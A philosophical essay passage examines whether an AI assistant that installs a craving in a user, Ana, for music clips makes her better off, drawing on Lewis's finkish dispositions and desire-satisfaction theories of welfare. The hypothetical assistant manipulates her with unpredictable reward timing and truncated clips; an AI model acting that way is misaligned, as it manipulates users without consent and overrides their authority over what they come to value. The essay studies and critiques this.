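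A dispositional theory needs this distinction because the date at which it assesses a person's dispositions matters only if they have changed. If the man was already disposed to value opera, opera was already valuable, at least for him, and the recommender only helped him find it. If the recommender gave him the disposition, opera's value depends on whether the theory uses his new dispositions or his earlier ones.

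The obvious way to find out what he was disposed to like is to play him some opera, but hearing it may change his dispositions. Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in simpler cases, such as glasses and electric wires.

### When a test changes what it tests

On the simple analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. A glass is fragile, for example, if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting this analysis. Martin imagined a machine, the "electro-fink", connected to a dead wire. The machine makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it, so the simple analysis wrongly counts the dead wire as live. The machine can also run in reverse, shutting off a live wire at the first touch, and the analysis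 then wrongly counts that wire as dead.

Lewis calls a disposition finkish if testing for it would remove it, and calls the lack of a disposition finkish if testing for it would produce the disposition. The same could happen with desires. A recommender might give someone a taste for opera while testing whether he has one. It might also play the same aria so often to someone disposed to love opera that he tires of opera before he comes to love it.

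Lewis argues that something could toughen a fragile glass in time to save it, even if the change is gradual and the glass has started to break, because breaking takes time too and can be interrupted. A fast circuit breaker, for example, lets a little current through but cuts it off before it can electrocute anyone. Acquiring a taste usually takes much longer than breaking a glass, so a system has plenty of time to interfere.

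### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps the idea of a test but adds a condition about what the thing was like beforehand. When a blow breaks a fragile glass, some property of the glass joins with the blow to cause the breaking. He calls this property the causal basis of the fragility. His repaired analysis asks what would happen if the glass kept that property for long enough:

x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t, and there is some later time t′ such that, if s happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, then s and B together would be an x-complete cause of r.

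An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over a glass, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break, but it is as fragile as the unprotected glasses from the same production line because it is exactly like them. Lewis also describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will come to grief, but the disposition that makes him dangerous to bother belongs to his very big brother.

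A cause is x-complete if it includes all of x's own properties that the effect depends on, even if it leaves out events outside x. Without this requirement, a glass with only half the properties needed for fragility could count as fragile. If a blow supplied the other half, the first half would help cause the breaking, even though the glass was not fragile before the blow.

Lewis's paper does not apply the analysis to acquired desires, so applying it to Ana extends it. On this extension, exposure reveals a desire if it works through what the person was already like, and installs one if it first has to change what the person is like.

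### Two versions of Ana's case

In the first version, Ana has loved intricate rhythms since childhood. The clips come from a drumming tradition she has never heard, and for two months she can't follow the beat and gets little out of them. In the third month she begins to hear the patterns, and from then on she wants clips. Her love of rhythm predates the clips and, together with the music, explains why she wants more, so the assistant has revealed a desire.

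In the second version, the clips are ordinary tunes that Ana understands the first time she hears them. The assistant plays them at unpredictable intervals, waits for moments when she is bored, and cuts each one off just before the tune resolves. After two months she reaches for a clip whenever she has nothing to do. She hears nothing in the music that she didn't hear in the first week, but the assistant has installed a craving she didn't have before.

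Ana's satisfaction could follow the same course whether the assistant revealed her desire or installed it, so researchers can't distinguish the two from its record of her satisfaction. Whether the desire lasts isn't enough evidence either, because an installed craving can persist and an old taste can fade. As a better test, researchers could randomly assign people like Ana to either the assistant's schedule or an ordinary playlist of the same music clips. If only the first group came to want the clips, the schedule would be the likely cause.

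Lewis also describes a glass that is fragile because of one causal basis, B₁. A blow would replace B₁ with another basis, B₂, which also makes glass fragile. The glass would break, but not because of the fragility it had before. Similarly, Ana might have been disposed to love the clips for their rhythm, and the assistant might have removed that disposition and given her a craving for interruptions. The clips were already valuable by her original dispositions, but her present desire for them is installed. The company could truthfully say that she would have loved them anyway, but that would not settle whether it was entitled to tamper with her.

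### Which property to hold fixed

Exposure can reveal a desire even though it changes the person's brain. All learning changes the brain, and without some change the man could not even remember the opera, so requiring an unchanged brain would mean that no desire could be revealed. Lewis rejects a similar requirement for glass, because a glass that kept its whole intrinsic character when struck could not bend, compress or vibrate, and so could not break. Only the causal basis has to stay the same, so Ana's ear for the new rhythms can improve while her love of rhythm continues.

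A more serious problem is that B could be too general. In the second version, Ana's brain forms habits when rewards arrive unpredictably. She has this property from the start and keeps it throughout, and it may be the only property of hers that combines with the schedule to cause her craving. Lewis's analysis would then imply that she was disposed to want clips all along, and the craving would look like a revealed desire.

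Stating exactly which disposition is in question solves the problem. Ana was disposed to want clips in response to two months of the schedule, but not in response to learning what the clips are like. Lewis's theory of value concerns how people respond to the fullest imaginative acquaintance with a thing, so her response to the schedule doesn't make the clips valuable. Similarly, annoyances can make a man irascible, as Lewis mentions, but a calm man isn't irascible just because ten years of annoyances would make him so.

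We also need to specify the response. Lewis discusses a story in which someone who hates styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. The dish would break, but not by the direct and standard process that breaks glasses, and Lewis is unsure whether calling it fragile would be false or only misleading. By contrast, he thinks everyone would call HIV lethal, even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other pathogens. Only some dispositional words seem to require a particular route from stimulus to response.

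A theory of value needs to settle whether something is valuable only if the desire for it is revealed rather than installed. Suppose that when Ana first looks closely at the music clips, the assistant praises her taste, and the praise makes her want them. Her acquaintance with the clips has led to the desire, but only through the praise. It seems reasonable to exclude desires formed this way, since she is responding to the assistant more than to the music.

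A theory that excludes such routes still has to allow for repetition, because nobody can fully imagine opera after ten minutes of it. Repetition can improve acquaintance by helping a listener follow the voices and the plot. It can also change what he wants without improving his grasp of the music, as it did in the second version of Ana's case. Often it will both improve his grasp and change what he wants. Someone who trains her ear may learn to hear finer differences and gain a new pleasure in doing so, and there may be no fact about whether she was already disposed to feel that pleasure. In such cases there is no clear distinction between revealing a desire and installing one, and more information about her brain might not make it clearer.

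A company could say that Ana was really disposed to love clips, and that her impatience with fragments of music was masking this. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird reject the similar claim that people have a straightforward disposition to follow a rule, which other dispositions mask. They object that at least some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person. If Ana's impatience is as lasting as her love of rhythm, it is hard to see why only the love of rhythm should show what she is really like.

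Lewis is more permissive, because he thinks a thing can have opposite dispositions at once, as long as one of them is finkish. A theory of value that accepted this might count clips as valuable for Ana even though her impatience would always stop her from coming to want them.

### Whether everything would be valuable

With enough pressure, people could probably acquire almost any desire. A man who spent years alone, with drugs and rewards for sorting gravel by colour, might come to want little else. If something is valuable whenever there are conditions under which we would value it, then sorting gravel is valuable, and so is nearly everything else. Such a theory is empty, since it provides no reason to prefer playing the cello to sorting gravel. Lewis's analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* suggests an answer to this objection, though he does not raise it there. Being disposed to acquire a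 disposition is different from having it. A theory can therefore specify one set of conditions, such as full acquaintance, and exclude what people would value after years of pressure.

This answer depends heavily on the choice of conditions. Simon Blackburn considered theories of this form in *Circles, finks, smells and biconditionals* (1993). According to Macdonald's *What is Colour?* (2015), Blackburn's formula was that a thing has some quality if and only if it is such as to elicit the judgement that it has that quality from persons P in circumstances C. Macdonald, who is mainly interested in colour, reports that Blackburn was sceptical about how much such formulas could explain. The formula does not specify P or C, and much depends on how a theorist fills them in.

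Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, shows that the formula can become trivial if its conditions and observers are poorly specified. For example, something is square if and only if it is disposed to look square to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight, in conditions conducive to doing so correctly. This is bound to be true, but it doesn't show that being square depends on anyone's responses. To avoid triviality, the conditions and observers must be specified without reference to correct judgment, for example as good light, a plain view and statistically normal observers.

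A theory of value can go wrong in the same way. Suppose clips are valuable if and only if people would value them "under conditions that bring out good taste". The result then depends on what counts as good taste. A critic of the feed could choose conditions under which people would never value clips, and its owner could choose two months of daily use. Smith's theory of rightness also builds principles such as limited altruism into the conditions under which people deliberate. Those principles are not trivial if reason supports them independently, but they then largely determine what is right, and people's prior dispositions to desire matter less.

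Specifying "acquaintance without any influence that installs desires" is circular, because it uses the distinction it is supposed to explain. The philosopher Sungho Choi made a comparable move for fragility by building the absence of finks and other interference into the description of the test. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that it is hard to see how anyone could list everything to exclude without relying on the concept of fragility. For both fragility and desires, appealing to unspecified "standard conditions" avoids the circularity but leaves it unclear what the test is.

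Even well-chosen conditions might alter the person they are meant to test. Fully imagining ten years of clips could take Ana months and might change her. *The chameleon's revenge* (2011) discusses the philosopher Crispin Wright's remedy, which is to state the conditions first: if they hold, then a thing has the quality if and only if it produces the response. Changes caused by the conditions then can't make the formula false. But the formula implies nothing about cases where the conditions don't hold, and they rarely hold, since few people ever fully imagine anything.

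Lewis's repair handles this case better, because it depends on what Ana would value if she kept the relevant property while imagining the clips. Another argument in his paper, which doesn't rely on the repair, supports the same conclusion. Saul Kripke imagined "killer yellow", a shade that would instantly kill anyone who saw it, which seems to be a counterexample to dispositional theories of colour. Lewis replies that only the viewer's disposition to respond is finkish. The shade can still be disposed to look yellow to people as they would be if they kept that disposition. Likewise, something could be valuable even if fully imagining it would destroy a person's disposition to value it.

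A theorist could avoid both triviality and circularity by choosing conditions that people can check without knowing which option someone will end up preferring. For example, Ana might hear enough clips to know them well, at times she picks herself and with no rewards attached, and try the cello just as thoroughly. These conditions aren't a complete account of full acquaintance, and the theorist would have to explain why they are the right ones. But they don't guarantee that Ana will prefer the cello. If she ended up wanting clips, someone who had accepted the conditions beforehand would have good reason to think she had been disposed to want them all along.

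## Whether satisfying an induced desire makes the person better off

Even if clips have become valuable because Ana is now disposed to value them, her year with the assistant may not have gone well for her. A theory of value concerns what is worth wanting, while a theory of welfare concerns what is good for a particular person. Step 4 needs a theory of welfare, and the desire-satisfaction theory suits it best.

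The simplest form of desire-fulfillment theory holds that getting what we want is good in itself for us, and that wanting something we don't get is bad for us (Heathwood 2014, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). Most of its defenders add that satisfying a stronger desire benefits us more. The theory can conflict with Lewis's theory of value. If Ana craves clips but wishes she didn't, clips are not a value for her on Lewis's theory, but on the simplest desire theory she benefits every time she gets one.

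Satisfying a person's desire also doesn't always seem to benefit her. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never finds out. It is implausible that the recovery made Parfit's life go better, so he considers a version of the desire theory that counts only a person's desires about her own life. Ana's desires for the cello and for clips are both about her own life, so this restriction excludes neither.

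### Three ways to add up Ana's year

| Standard | Year of clips | Year of cello |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction as she feels it each month | (2 × 2) + (10 × 9) = 94 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Her original desire, applied to every month | 12 × 2 = 24 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| The induced desire, applied to every month | 12 × 9 = 108 | 12 × 1 = 12 |

By the first standard, the clips made Ana better off, though they would not have if the arrangement had ended before month five. By the second, they left her with only a third of the value the year could have had. The third favours the clips by a huge margin, but it is hard to see why it should guide the assistant in January, when Ana doesn't have the induced desire and need never have it, so the serious dispute is between the first two.

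### Addiction and Arneson's pill

Parfit uses an example to argue against simply adding up satisfied desires. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant, but going without for more than an hour would be very painful. Over forty years, you would satisfy more than 14,000 strong desires while frustrating a weaker desire not to be an addict. A theory that adds up satisfied desires therefore implies that the injection benefits you.

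Parfit expects that you would turn down the offer of addiction, and the case led him to favour counting global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and on this view the thousands of morning cravings are not counted separately.

Some desire theorists reply that only desires involving real attraction count. The addict's craving drives him to inject, but nothing about the injection appeals to him. On this view, the drug brings him little or no benefit, and the theory can keep adding up satisfied desires. This reply is somewhat relevant to real assistants, because Kirk and colleagues found signs in a month-long trial that people wanted a chatbot more while liking it less. But it doesn't help with Ana if her 9 units a month come from clips she enjoys.

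Ana's global preferences protect her only if the assistant doesn't change them. In January she would rather have a life with the cello in it, but by June she may prefer her life as it is. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a more drastic change. He is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would raise his total satisfaction over his lifetime. The pill could also change his preferences about his life as a whole, so counting only those would not show that he should refuse it.

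Rawls (1982), in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, objected that people who accept such trades would be "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment or loyalty whenever another life would bring more overall satisfaction. If Arneson would exchange Sam for television if doing so brought him enough satisfaction, it is doubtful that he loves Sam in the way he thinks.

This is a strong objection to living by the theory, but a weaker one to the theory itself. A good husband might never consider leaving his wife for more satisfaction, even if leaving would give him more. Arneson could also decide that he is a bare person and take the pill, since someone who cares more about satisfaction as such than about any particular source of it has no obvious reason to refuse.

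### Creating desires in order to satisfy them

Rawls had assumed that, under a desire theory, people should have as many satisfied desires as possible. In a 1989 reply, the philosopher Brian Barry thought it more plausible that the good lies in satisfying the wants people actually have. On that view, we have reason to satisfy existing desires but no reason to create new ones that will then be satisfied. Barry modelled this on a slogan in population ethics, that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people.

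In an example from Christoph Fehige, someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and then gives Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. This hardly seems to do her a favour. If a man rearranged the world to match his beliefs, we would think he had misunderstood the point of having true beliefs. Changing Kate's desires to match the world looks like the same mistake in reverse. Connie Rosati adds that what is good for someone should suit her as she is. After indoctrination or brain surgery, a person may care about new things, but only because somebody has changed her to fit them.

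There are also good reasons to think that creating desires can benefit people. Introducing a friend to a dish or a hobby that she comes to love seems to do her good. A person who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something. And if giving someone a desire she can never satisfy harms her, it would be odd if giving her one she can satisfy never benefited her.

Even someone who agrees with Barry should admit that clips are good for Ana once she wants them. From month three on, she gets 90 units from clips and would get only 10 from the cello. Suppose her brother knows in January that the assistant will change her and can't prevent it. If he buys her good headphones for the clips, that benefits her too, even though she doesn't yet want them.

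So step 4 combines two acts, creating Ana's craving for clips and satisfying it. Supplying the clips benefits her given that she craves them, but this doesn't settle whether she benefits from the two acts together. Similarly, giving crutches to a man after breaking his leg helps him only in comparison with leaving him without any.

### Which desires count

A desire theorist who denies that the assistant benefited Ana needs a rule that excludes her future craving. Counting only informed desires, as Peter Railton does according to Murphy (1999), wouldn't be enough, because Ana might still have the craving if she were fully informed. The rule would have to depend on when a desire exists or what causes it.

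One rule counts only the desires a person has at the time of the judgement. This gives the cello 72 and clips 24 in January, but 12 and 108 in June, so how well the year went for Ana depends on when the judgement is made. The rule also makes it hard to explain why a young man who cares nothing about his old age should save for it. And if the best life for a person is by definition the one she now most wants, a woman who gladly gives up her career to nurse her father can't be sacrificing anything.

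Another rule counts only desires that will exist whatever is done. During the first two months, Ana wants the cello either way. After that, she wants the cello only if the assistant helps her with it, and clips only if it feeds her clips, so only her desire in the first two months counts. If that desire is only about those two months, the cello wins by 12 to 4. If it is about the whole year, the cello wins by 72 to 24. This rule handles saving better, because the young man will want money in old age whether he saves or not. It also explains the headphones case, since Ana's craving will exist whatever her brother does.

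But then how well off Ana is depends on who is choosing. The assistant can decide whether she gets the craving, so from its point of view changing her brings no benefit. Her brother has no control over the craving, so from his point of view it counts, and the change raises her total by 22 units. If Ana has no control over it either, she too should regard the change as a benefit. The assistant would have to deny that it was doing her good while she correctly expected that it was. Many people are drawn to Barry's view because it respects a person's own perspective, but this result doesn't respect Ana's.

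A theorist could instead count only the desires a person actually comes to have. If the assistant helps Ana with the cello, she wants the cello all year. If it feeds her clips, she wants the cello for two months and clips for ten. Judged by the desires she has in the second case, a year of cello would have been worth (2 × 6) + (10 × 1) = 22.

| Ana's actual desires if the assistant... | Score for the cello year | Score for the clips year |
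|---|---|---|
| helps her learn the cello | 72 | 24 |
| feeds her clips | 22 | 94 |

Under this rule, whichever option the assistant takes turns out to have been the better one. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher with the same problem. He can take a teaching job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will end up preferring whichever life he leads. To find out which life is better for him, he would first have to know which he will choose. But if he already believes he will go to Oxford, he has nothing left to deliberate about. The rule is also a poor check on a company, which could feed Ana clips and afterwards truthfully report that they were the best thing for her.

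The answer stays the same if we always use people's actual desires, even to judge lives they didn't lead. Bykvist objects that this loses much of the appeal of a desire theory, which was supposed to adapt to the person. However different the fiddler might have become, we would still judge his life in Sweden by the Oxford philosopher's tastes. Nor can we use this standard to judge the possible lives of a child who is never conceived.

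### Letting each self judge the life it leads

Bykvist proposes comparing how much a person would favour each life while leading it. The Oxford philosopher's opinion of fiddling is therefore irrelevant to how good the fiddler's life is for the fiddler. For Ana, this means comparing 72 with 94 in the table of her actual desires and ignoring the other two figures. By this measure, the clips made her better off, and step 4 is true.

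That conclusion goes further than Bykvist does. His proposal is about attitudes to a life as a whole, and he assumes for simplicity that these stay the same throughout it. Ana might enjoy every clip and still think, looking back in December, that it had been a poor year. He also says he has not dealt with conflicts between desires at different times, or with creating new desires and satisfying them. *Prudence for Changing Selves*, his paper from the previous year, takes a similar approach to prudent action, and again the attitudes of a self that never leads a given life are irrelevant.

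The proposal can favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In one of Bykvist's cases, a person could lead either of two lives. If she leads the first, she scores it at 0, meaning that she is indifferent to it, and the second at −2. If she leads the second, she scores the first at 8 and the second at 6. She prefers the first life whichever she leads, but she would be indifferent to it while living it, whereas she would like the second. Bykvist concludes that the second life is better for her, and that a person's preference between two lives doesn't determine which is better.

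That is fairly convincing when the choice is between indifference and liking. It is less convincing in the example from Carroll and colleagues, where the original person and the changed one both prefer that the system do nothing. Bykvist's method compares the original person's 5 for inaction with the changed person's 20 for influence, so the influence counts as a benefit. Both selves are content with the lives they lead, and the result depends entirely on whether the second self's 20 really represents more than the first self's 5. Bykvist thinks we make such comparisons all the time, for instance when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. But a system could also raise its score by making someone a more generous rater, without benefiting them.

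### An astronaut and a house painter

The philosopher Dale Dorsey accepts that new satisfied desires can make someone better off, but denies that this gives her a reason to acquire them. In his example, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that would make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey grants that she would be equally well off either way. He still thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, because her reasons come from what she wants independently of taking it. Similarly, someone could accept that Ana's total would rise from 72 to 94 but deny that she has any self-interested reason to let the assistant change her.

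This separates prudence from welfare in a way that is hard to accept. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change Your Desires...*, argues that if Faith will be equally well off either way, prudence can't favour one option over the other. He suspects that Dorsey's example is persuasive because of features that shouldn't matter: people dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for years, and being an astronaut looks like the greater achievement.

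Heathwood removes these features in two steps. In the first, Faith doesn't need a pill, because thinking about the decision for longer would make her prefer to stay a pilot. If her reasons must be independent of what she does, it would be a mistake for her to keep thinking, which seems wrong. The second step removes the other two features. Riesen has to paint his new house white or grey. Neither colour is objectively better, and he has no long-held desire for either. He prefers white now, but would prefer grey if he thought about it for longer, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. It doesn't matter whether he chooses white now or thinks some more and chooses grey. But under a rule that ignores every desire that depends on the choice, he should choose white now.

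The house is a good counterexample to that rule, but it is not much like Ana's case. Riesen changes his own mind, and he may have been disposed all along to prefer grey once he had thought about it enough. If so, he discovers a desire by thinking rather than installing a new one. A theorist could count only the desires that a person is already disposed to form, including those she has yet to discover. These would include Riesen's preference for grey, and Ana's desire for clips if it comes from her old love of rhythm, but not a craving that the assistant installed.

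### Education, recovery and parenthood

Any view that discounts created desires also discounts some that people are glad to have gained. Bricker (1980) observes in *Prudence* that people's values change throughout their lives, and that what someone thinks good at one time may conflict radically with what they think good at another. People often bring about such changes deliberately. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives the example of people who choose to become parents, knowing that this will very likely change what they value. Much of what makes parenthood rewarding comes from loving a particular child, and nobody has that desire beforehand. If created desires don't count, someone deciding whether to have a child can't count those rewards.

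Recovery from depression raises a similar problem. A depressed man who wants almost nothing has few desires for treatment to satisfy, apart from a wish to suffer less. If treatment restores his interest in food, friends and work, satisfying those interests seems to be a large part of the benefit. The same seems true of the child who learns to love algebra from a tutoring program.

A theory that counts undiscovered dispositions can explain some of these benefits, since the depressed man may still be disposed to enjoy his friends' company. New interests can also serve desires that a person would have had anyway. A child who learns algebra may be less bored, and may find it easier to make friends or earn a living. But this explanation treats her love of algebra only as a means to other things, when part of algebra's value to her seems to be that she loves it.

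These views also have trouble explaining why dying young is bad. A carefree teenager may have hardly any desires about the distant future. If his existing desires are the only ones that matter, he loses little by dying early, because the many desires he would have formed and satisfied don't count.

Fehige holds that frustrated desires are bad for us but satisfied ones are never good in themselves, so creating a desire and then satisfying it doesn't make anyone better off. This implies that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born. It also wouldn't necessarily protect Ana, because replacing a desire with one that is easier to satisfy reduces frustration as well as increasing satisfaction. If 10 units a month would satisfy her completely under either desire, the cello leaves her 4 short each month, or 48 over the year. Clips leave her 8 short in each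 of the first two months and 1 short in each month after that, or 26 over the year.

Someone who is neutral about creating satisfied desires within a life will tend to be neutral about creating happy people as well. They may then give less priority to preventing human extinction, because they don't count the absence of future happy lives as a loss, though extinction could still be terrible for the people alive at the time. Some philosophers welcome neutrality about creating happy people because it also implies that creating a happier person doesn't make up for killing a contented one. Others would see it as a reason to reject neutrality about creating satisfied desires.

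A compromise is to count the satisfaction of created desires, but give it less weight than the satisfaction of desires people already have. Suppose Ana's satisfaction as she feels it gets weight k, and her original desire gets weight 1 − k. The year of clips then scores 94k + 24(1 − k), which beats the cello's 72 only if k is above about 0.69. Someone who holds this view could approve of parenthood, where the gain is often large, and object to what the assistant did to Ana. But they would still have to endorse changing her if the gain were large enough, and nobody has a principled way to choose k.

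### Whether the benefit matters

Someone could accept that the clips made Ana better off and still think changing her was wrong for another reason. Her opposition in January may prove little, since people often misjudge their own good, but her case differs from ordinary misjudgement. Ordinarily, people neglect something they do or will care about anyway, like the young man who won't save. If Ana sticks with the cello, she will never crave the clips, so in ignoring that craving she neglects nothing that any version of her will ever care about.

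Another response is that manipulation tends to go wrong in practice. The manipulator may misjudge the effects, and habitually ignoring consent damages trust. These are good reasons, and they apply strongly to a system whose only evidence of Ana's welfare is that she keeps clicking. But they don't rule out that changing her without her consent would be fine if the assistant could be sure of the results.

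One might also deny that the two years can be compared, because the desires involved are too different. If so, we could not say that the clips benefited Ana or that they harmed her. As Arneson puts it, if we learned that a friend had swallowed the pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. Her welfare would also give us no reason to stop someone from slipping her the pill. Few people who object to what the assistant did would accept that.

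Nobody can rewrite a human brain as reliably as the pill does, but the example can still test a theory. If the theory is wrong about the pill, it may also be wrong about smaller changes of the same kind, and Ana's change needs only a few months of music clips. Artificial minds, if any turn out to have welfare, might also be easier to reprogram than human brains.

The simplest response is that manipulating people without their consent is wrong even when it benefits them. But then the purpose of a ban on manipulation is unclear. If the change really is better for Ana, someone who refrains on principle is not doing so for her sake. And if the ban applies only to one's own conduct, it gives her brother no reason to stop the assistant, although Ana might care just as much about his stopping it.

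The best answer is probably that the ban protects Ana's authority over her own life. She has an interest in deciding what she will come to care about, and that interest need not be part of her welfare. It resembles a patient's right to refuse an operation that would help her. It would also give Ana's brother a reason to intervene, since the assistant would be making a decision that belongs to her. Someone who thinks everything we owe people depends on their welfare will reject this answer. They will have to deny that the clips benefited Ana or accept that, apart from the practical risks, the assistant did nothing wrong. Anyone else can consistently accept step 4 and reject step 5.

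## Whether considered judgement is a safer standard

Ana's assistant benefits from her craving because it serves whatever she wants at the time. Its developers could instead make it serve her considered judgement, meaning her belief, after reflection, about what is good for her or worth wanting. People often want things they think are worthless. If Ana craves clips in month six but still believes, when she stops to think, that the cello is a better use of her evenings, an assistant that followed her judgement would suggest cello practice, so it would have gained nothing by giving her the craving.

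Gabriel pointed out that a system aimed at values would in practice follow people's beliefs about value. A developer can align a system with those beliefs while accepting that they are sometimes false. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person's beliefs, under the right conditions, determine what is good for her.

### Dorsey's judgement subjectivism

Dorsey, who invented the case of Faith and the astronaut pill, defends the bolder view in *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012). Subjectivists about well-being hold that something is good for a person if and only if she values it under the proper conditions. Most have assumed that valuing something means desiring it, but Dorsey argues that a person values something to the extent that she judges it good for her.

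Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, sets out the case for judgment subjectivism before attacking it. Many philosophers think that nothing can be good for a person if she is completely indifferent to it. A man with no interest in gardening doesn't benefit from a garden just because gardens are nice to have. Most subjectivists conclude that a garden would be good for him only if he wanted one. Dorsey replies that wanting something isn't enough, using the example of a recovering addict who wants a drug but doesn't value taking it. Calling the drug good for him would also alienate him from his own good, because taking it conflicts with what he values.

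Simple belief isn't enough either. Someone may believe that being a philosopher is good for him while denying that any of the things philosophers do all day are good for him. Or he may believe it only because he expects philosophy to make him rich and famous. Dorsey adds a condition for each problem, and Kelley states the result roughly as follows:

x is good for S if and only if S would believe that x is good for S, if S's beliefs about what is good for S were coherent and S had fully considered the relevant ways that x might be.

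On this theory, the 94 units of satisfaction in Ana's year of clips count only if she would also believe, after full consideration, that the clips were good for her. Step 4 of the argument therefore fails if the assistant changes only what she wants.

Lewis's theory also discounts a bare craving, since Ana may not want to want clips. But a depressed man may believe that seeing his friends is good for him without wanting to see them, or even wanting to want to. He values their company on Dorsey's theory but not on Lewis's. An assistant that served his judgement would remind him to call them, which seems right.

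A theory based on judgement can also handle people who want their own lives to go badly. On a desire theory, if such a person's life goes badly, she gets what she wants, which makes her life go better, so the theory can't settle how well off she is. Wanting a bad life is different from judging that it would be good for her, so a theory like Dorsey's avoids this paradox. Davies (2023) argues in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* that such a theory still faces a different one.

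### Why Lewis chose desire

Lewis rejects the idea that valuing something means judging or believing that it is valuable. One reason the idea wouldn't suit him is that he defines values in terms of valuing, so if "to value" meant "to believe to be a value", his definition would be circular. He also wants a conceptual connection between value and motivation. A desire to desire something already involves wanting, whereas a belief might leave a person unmoved.

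A judgement theorist can answer the charge of circularity by giving up the aim of defining "good". Pieces of paper count as money partly because people take them to be money, and this is true even though it would be circular as a definition. But they are also money because people hand over goods for them. If, by contrast, only Ana's judgement makes the cello good for her, it is hard to see what she was trying to find out before she made up her mind.

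Smith offers some help with the charge about motivation. People deliberate by judging which options are desirable, and then they act. If someone could sensibly judge an option desirable and respond "so what?", deliberation would never lead to action. Adding a desire to do whatever is desirable doesn't solve the problem, because we would then have to explain where that desire came from. Smith infers that people who judge an option desirable are normally motivated, at least somewhat, to choose it. But on his theory the link holds because such judgements are about what one would desire. Dorsey's theory concerns judgements about what is good for oneself, so he would need another explanation of the link.

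Sobel (2017) raises a simpler doubt in *How to be a Subjectivist*, where he is not tempted to say that things are valuable because we think they are. If chocolate ice cream is better for someone than vanilla, that seems to be because she likes it more, and her belief that it is better for her adds little. Music clips look much the same in this respect. If Ana decided after reading an article that clips were good for her, but every one of them bored her, few people would say that the article had made them good for her.

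Some people lack the beliefs that Dorsey's theory requires. Kelley imagines Felicity, a philosophy professor persuaded by various arguments that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to have a happy marriage, loving children, real friendships and a talent for the piano. Kelley also imagines Mallory, who holds the same view and whose captors torture her every day. Because neither woman believes that anything is good or bad for her, the theory implies that both lives have zero value for the women living them. As Kelley says, nobody can escape the harm of torture by coming to believe that harm doesn't exist.

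The philosopher Eden Lin had already made a similar objection about newborns, who can be better or worse off without having any beliefs about it. Dorsey replied that a different theory applies to creatures that can't yet value things. That reply doesn't cover Felicity, who can judge what is good for her and has concluded that nothing is. *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare* (2022) responds to both objections by treating such judgements as one of several components of a typical desire. That would make the two theories closer than Dorsey suggests.

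Mallory's case shows how little judgement could protect people from a persuasive system. On Dorsey's theory, an assistant that talked its users into Felicity's philosophy would have made it impossible to harm them. This is a strong reason not to treat judgement as what makes things good. It is a weaker objection to the developer's more modest proposal to use Ana's judgement as fallible evidence, because the developer can also consider whether she is in pain.

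### What a fully informed person would want

Another option is to keep desire as the standard but correct it. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) illustrates the appeal with a thirsty man who would no longer want the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison. The information seems to improve his desire. Full-information theories generalise from such cases. They are a form of idealisation, which counts only the desires a person would have if improved in some way.

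Richard Brandt's 1979 version is based on what a person's fully informed self would desire. In 1986, Railton asked instead what that informed self would want the actual person to want. The difference matters when the actual person needs something the informed self doesn't. An Ana who understood everything about the cello might have no use for beginners' lessons, but she could still want the real Ana to take some. Philosophers call this imaginary self an Ideal Advisor.

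Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from harder choices than the poisoned glass, such as the choice between a religious life and a secular one. Each life would give the person different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, distinguishes two objections that Rosati makes to the Ideal Advisor.

One problem is that the advisor might be very different from the person she advises. Imagine a woman who lacks empathy and freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor would need empathy to understand how this feels to them, but the woman may not care what an empathetic version of herself recommends, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Similarly, an advisor who fully understood Ana's life with the craving might need to have felt it. In January, Ana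 could reasonably ask why she should take advice from an advisor who had.

The other objection is that there may be no such advisor. A normal person must be sympathetic to fully appreciate a life of attention to others, and rather obtuse to fully appreciate a life of ignoring them. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. A theory could also require less, for example that people know as much about their options as they can.

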